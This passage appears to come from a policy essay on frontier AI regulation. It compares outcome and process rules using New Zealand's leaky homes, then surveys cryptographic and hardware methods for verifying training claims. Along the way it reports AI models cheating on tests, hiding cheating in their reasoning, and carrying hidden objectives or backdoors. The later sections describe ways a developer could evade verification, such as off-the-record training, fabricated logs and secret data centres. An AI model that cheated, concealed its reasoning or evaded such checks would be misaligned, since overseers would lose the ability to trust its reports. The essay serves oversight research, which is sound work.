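Outcome-based rules worked much worse in New Zealand. Its 1992 building code replaced detailed instructions to builders with required results. Roofs and outside walls had to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage. Cladding generally had to last at least 15 years, and the structural frame at least 50. Builders could follow a published method, which the authorities had to accept, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would meet the code.

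Over the next decade, builders put up thousands of homes with small eaves or none, complicated roofs and smooth cladding fixed directly to a timber frame. Rain got in through cracks and badly sealed windows, and it couldn't drain away because there was no gap behind the cladding. Many frames were made of untreated pine, which rots quickly when it stays wet. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. The number of homes was very uncertain, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, because many owners didn't yet know that their walls were rotting.

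The code's goal was sensible, but hardly anybody could check in time whether a wall met it. A council officer could read the drawings and visit the site, but had no quick test to show that an unfamiliar wall would stay dry for 15 years. The cladding hid the frame, so an owner who noticed a stain several years later would have to cut the wall open to find out how bad the damage was. By then, builders had used the same design on many other homes. These homes show why the ISO and IEC drafting rules exclude lifetime requirements that nobody can verify in a reasonably short time.

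Penalties didn't make up for the lack of a test. Private certifiers competed for builders' business, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Some developers set up a separate company for each project and closed it afterwards, so owners who wanted compensation often had only the council left to sue. Peter May, a political scientist who studied the failure in 2003, thought the system had given the industry flexibility without enough accountability.

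Supporters of outcome rules can fairly say that the wording of the code was only part of the problem. An official timber standard, a specific rule about materials, allowed untreated pine. Vancouver also had thousands of leaking flats in the 1980s and 1990s, under a more prescriptive code. So a bad technique can spread under either kind of rule, but when a prescribed technique fails, officials at least know what to change.

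New Zealand kept its outcome rule and made the accepted ways of meeting it more specific. Officials brought back treated timber for frames at risk of getting wet and required a drainage gap behind the cladding on riskier designs. The government also introduced licences for builders and accreditation for the bodies that approve their work.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The packaging rules worked better than the New Zealand code mainly because regulators could measure the result and learned about failures sooner. Such rules also need inspectors skilled enough to recognise a failure and someone who can impose a penalty. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions for some risks.

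| Condition | Child-resistant packaging | New Zealand walls | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can measure the result before sale | Yes, with panels of children and adults | Not over 15 years | For common failures, if the model behaves similarly in use |
| Failures become visible quickly | Fairly quickly, in poisoning records | Often after several years | Quickly for a botched coding task, slowly or never for hidden misuse |
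| Inspectors can judge compliance | Yes, by counting opened packages | Often not, for unfamiliar designs | A small number of experts can, with enough access |
| Somebody can be made to pay | Yes, the manufacturer | Often only the council | Yes, but a catastrophe could cost more than the developer has |

People who favour outcome rules can argue that everyday AI failures are more like faulty caps than leaking walls, because testing and monitoring reveal them quickly. They can also point out that process rules have modest benefits. If an AI management standard cut cheating by 20 per cent, the same proportion as for workplace injuries, Gemini 4 Neon's rate in Gray Swan's tests would fall from 8.0 to 6.4 per cent, which is still eight times GPT-6.2 Astra's rate.

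Supporters of process rules see the worst AI risks as more like the New Zealand walls. A hidden objective could go unnoticed for years, and a developer could repeat the same training mistake in several models before anybody found it. Supporters can add that 20 per cent fewer injuries is a substantial gain for a rule that doesn't set a limit on injuries. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found larger gains where operations were complex and closely interdependent. They studied 211 US manufacturers, but the operations of a company running thousands of AI agents on shared systems seem complex and interdependent too.

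However, researchers could measure the benefit of certification only because someone was already counting injuries, days out of compliance or pounds of chemicals. Process rules are most attractive for AI where nobody can count the harm, and studies like these can't show whether such rules work there. A developer might also learn less from its own records in those cases. A factory manager who changes a procedure can see whether injuries fall, while a developer that searches for hidden objectives and finds none doesn't know whether the search would have detected them.

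Self-reported figures also need careful interpretation. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the pollution that companies report, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. If AI incident reports rise after Illinois begins compulsory audits in 2028, developers may be reporting incidents more honestly rather than causing more of them.

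It also isn't obvious that regulators should impose the heaviest penalties they can. Potoski and Prakash found better compliance in states whose regulators were less likely to fine polluters. They warn that this doesn't prove leniency works, since regulators may be lenient where companies already behave well. Frontier developers are at least few, rich and easy to find, unlike the one-project companies in New Zealand.

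### Moving from principles to rules

A regulator can change the kind of rule it uses over time. In "From Principles to Rules", a 2024 paper on frontier AI, Jonas Schuett and colleagues compare broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as requiring tests for dangerous capabilities with a named protocol. Both principles and rules can concern either outcomes or processes. For example, the 300 g limit for helmets is a specific outcome rule, and "manage risks responsibly" is a broad process principle.

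Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Principles last longer, but companies can't be sure what will satisfy them, and regulators need more skill to apply them. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, because the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood, safety practices are new and developers are best placed to improve them. Regulators would closely monitor how developers applied the principles and quickly build their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

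New Zealand started with principles but without the close supervision that Schuett and colleagues propose. California's SB 53 is closer to New Zealand's approach than to their proposal because it doesn't provide for routine inspections. A regulator that rarely looks inside a company won't learn enough to write better rules later.

People who want specific rules sooner can object that regulators often learn from harm. New Zealand's officials found out which walls leaked only after thousands of families had moved in. Waiting for harm is a bad way to learn about AI that could help someone start an epidemic, so regulators would have to learn from near misses and experiments instead.

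In 2024, regulators had little evidence to support a rule against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Training runs at OpenAI and Google have since provided some evidence. Regulators could now make that rule specific, while covering the search for hidden objectives with a broader principle until someone can show which search methods work.

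## Whether claims about training can be proved without revealing the method

Suppose a developer tells a regulator, "We computed no reward from the model's written reasoning." An assessor with confidential access can investigate this claim, but the public then has to trust the assessor, and a foreign government might not be willing to. Researchers are trying to replace some of that trust with checks that work even if the reward system stays secret.

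A claim that the model's reasoning did not affect its rewards is too vague to check, because "reasoning" might mean only what the model writes before its answer, or also the notes a coding agent saves in a file. A more exact claim would be that, in every update of the run that produced the released model, one fixed grading program computed each reward from only the task and the final answer. The developer would have to prove what the grading program does, that the run always used it, and that the run produced the model people are using.

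### Publishing a fingerprint

The developer can start by committing to its files, which means publishing a fingerprint of each one. A hash function produces this fingerprint, a short string that is often 64 characters long, from a file of any length. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. If the developer later shows the file to an assessor, the assessor hashes it and compares the result with the published fingerprint. An outsider could guess the contents of a short settings file and hash each guess, so the developer adds a long random number to the file before hashing. This check depends on nobody finding a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

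A developer can also commit to a million documents at once. It hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left. To prove later that a document was in the set, it reveals that document and about 20 intermediate fingerprints, but none of the other documents.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could fingerprint, sign and attach to a released model, including its data, code, software libraries, training settings, random seeds and logs. When Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters in *ReplayAudit*, fingerprinting and recording every step added only about half a per cent to the training time.

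To commit to a grading rule, the developer would publish the grading program's fingerprint before training, so it couldn't later show the assessor a more innocuous program. But the fingerprint doesn't prove that the developer trained with that program, and it could have used a different one.

### Re-running parts of the training

Somebody has to repeat some of the training to connect the files to the model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory for an inspector to collect. The developer would then have to explain the snapshot using training records.

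*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how an inspector can check a developer's training records. The developer hashes its data together with a random number, and the result determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document would change both, which makes it much harder to invent a false history that ends in the same model. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and later gives them to the inspector along with the data and code. The inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the weights.

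Repeating the whole run would take too much compute, so the inspector needs an easier way to find suspicious segments. A model briefly predicts text unusually well after training on it, so each checkpoint should do this for the latest documents. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped them. Choi and colleagues' checks, using 1 per cent of the data, took about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. These checks can't find undeclared documents, because the inspector doesn't know which documents to test. Re-running a segment can reveal them, but the inspector may miss a modest addition to a few segments.

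Even an honest re-run of training can give slightly different weights, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, rounding removes each 0.4 and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the rounding differences build up. An inspector can allow a margin of error, but a dishonest developer could hide changes within it. Alternatively, developers can fix the order of every calculation, which slows training.

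Three projects in 2026 made re-running more practical. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose every step anyone can reproduce exactly, even on a different type of chip, but they had to publish everything. Xia and colleagues gave an auditor access to parts of a fine-tuning run and the same type of chip. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) ran a recording program alongside the training program. The recorder replays about 1 per cent of the updates and produces a signed record that outsiders can check without seeing the method.

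| Project | Largest model | Cost | What the outsider sees or trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training for the cheap checks, plus any re-runs | Sees the data, code and weights |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About 5 times normal training | Sees everything |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion for an audit, 14 billion for exact re-runs | Training 13 to 50% slower at 7 billion | Sees the sampled data and weights |
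| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | Trusts that the developer can't tamper with the recording program |

Random sampling is much better at catching repeated violations than a single one. If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate a 5 per cent chance of catching one bad step and a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. If a system checks 1 per cent of updates at random, a developer that broke the rule in 300 updates would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling is poor at finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, because a developer can plant one with just a few documents. It works better for the grading rule, since penalising the reasoning in a handful of updates probably wouldn't change that reasoning much.

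To check the grading rule, an assessor would load a checkpoint and rerun the recorded tasks with the same random seeds to reproduce the model's answers. The assessor would then run the committed grader on those answers and see whether the rewards and updated weights matched the record. None of the four projects demonstrated this for reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it, because the model generates its data during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance.

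### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, either swaps the balls or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Your friend is therefore soon convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

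For an AI model, the developer turns a calculation into a huge set of equations, commits to the secret numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations. Checking the proof can take less than a second, but producing it takes a lot of computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that the largest model for which fine-tuning has been proved has 13 billion parameters. Proving a single step took about 250 seconds, even though the step changed only a small add-on to the model. The paper also cites an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive.

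*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving a test result instead of the training. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't adapt the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An assessor could use this to run an outcome test on secret weights, but the score wouldn't reveal how the developer had calculated rewards.

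A developer can also prove a single property of its training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a privacy example, in which the developer proves that it limited each training example's influence and added the declared amount of random noise. For the grading rule, the developer would prove that the grader's inputs never included the reasoning and that the resulting rewards determined the updates. The first seems fairly easy to prove, but the second requires a proof about the training calculation.

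Some systems let auditors choose what to check after training has finished. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can then request proofs about the data or the weights. An assessor could use such a system to investigate a risk that nobody had thought of during training.

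However, zero-knowledge proofs don't automatically hide the training procedure, which for many developers is the trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training can hide the data and the model but normally reveal the procedure, because it is part of what the verifier checks.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would hide the procedure too. The developer would write a detailed description of its training and publish only its fingerprint. During training, the developer's chips would publish fingerprints of intermediate results. The auditor would pick parts of the calculation at random, and the developer would run a public checking program on its own computers to prove that those parts followed the secret description. The developer could also commit in advance to a limit on computing power, or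 to using no reinforcement learning.

They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Nobody has built the system yet, and they estimate that a usable prototype is about three years away. The riskiest part is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change the weights, was done correctly. Nobody has done this for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use, and the first target is a model with only a million parameters.

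The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning yet either, so it couldn't check the grading rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with rewards from fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. If another model assigned the rewards, the developer would also have to prove how it trained that model.

### Audits inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one to test a model without revealing the model's weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer.

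Both sides first confirm what software the sealed area is running. The developer then uploads its model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted. The test runs inside the sealed area, and only the overall result comes out. The hardware signs a statement linking this result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and a public log stores the statement. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

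Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of running the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. Most of the difference came from using general-purpose processors, and they expect suitable AI chips to reduce the gap to about fivefold. Everyone still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Repeating the audit on hardware from different manufacturers would make the result more trustworthy, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the model.

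The two sides also have to trust the audit program. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic recently demonstrated how all parties could inspect such code. A program can reveal less than a human inspector, who may remember a secret, because it can return a single number and delete the rest.

This looks like the most useful of the four techniques for the grading rule in the near term, because a grader may be much smaller than the model it grades. The sealed area could run the secret grader on 10,000 pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the reasoning admits to cheating, and report how many pairs received different scores. If none did, the reasoning probably doesn't affect the grader's scores, although something the transcripts didn't include still might.

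The signed result would contain the grader's fingerprint, which the assessor could compare with the one in the training record. The assessor would also have to re-run some updates to confirm that training used this grader. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to re-run samples of fine-tuning inside secure hardware, so the developer might not have to reveal its method for this step either.

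### How a true claim can mislead

Even a perfect proof covers only the run that the developer recorded. The developer could train another model off the record, penalise it whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, and then use its transcripts as ordinary examples in the recorded run. The proof would correctly show that the recorded run never rewarded or penalised reasoning, but the released model might still have learned not to mention cheating in its reasoning.

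A developer could also fabricate consistent records of calculations that never took place. To prevent this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the auditor install network taps on the cables between the developer's machines to fingerprint the traffic independently. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps. It proposes re-running random samples on isolated computers for now, and using zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

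These devices can't monitor a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. Shavit would have governments track AI chips so that nobody could secretly amass them in large numbers. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to check that a known data centre isn't doing frontier training, without revealing what it is doing instead. Both proposals target large training runs, but fine-tuning a small model to write misleading transcripts might take only a few chips.

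Indirect signals are harder to rule out. A developer might delete every transcript that mentions cheating before training on the rest, or train five models and release the one whose reasoning looks cleanest. Both practices favour models that don't mention cheating, even though the developer never computes a reward from the reasoning.

Widening the rule to bar the reasoning from influencing training in any way would defeat much of the purpose of monitoring, because developers read reasoning partly to find faults in training. For example, an engineer who learned from the reasoning that a model was exploiting a broken test would not be allowed to repair the test. The rule therefore has to allow some influence, and somebody who understands the training has to judge whether the developer is abusing the exception.

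### How much a proved fact says about safety

A developer could prove that it followed the grading rule and still release a dangerous model. Donaghy and colleagues similarly concede that their model may be biased even though anyone can fully audit its training. Another risk is that standards will require whatever is easiest to prove. A developer might be able to prove how much computing power it used long before it could prove anything about its rewards, but a model trained with less computing power isn't necessarily safer.

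Supporters can reply that a proof at least provides evidence for what would otherwise be only a promise. The test with paired transcripts, for example, would probably have caught Google's accidental penalty. The evidence could also strengthen a safety case like the one for the coding agent, where the auditor might have seen a different grader from the one the developer used. Matching fingerprints backed by re-runs would largely remove that doubt.

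The value of a proof therefore depends on how strongly the proved fact is connected to safety. For written reasoning, the OpenAI and Google experiments provide some evidence of a connection. A proof that the training data excluded a list of dangerous biology papers would be less reassuring, because the model could have learned the same facts from textbooks or from another model's answers.

A standard could now require commitments, and assessors with confidential access could start by re-running small samples. But the largest model that Xia and colleagues re-ran exactly had about a thirtieth as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1. For a frontier model trained with reinforcement learning, the public would still have to take an assessor's word that the developer had used the grader it committed to.
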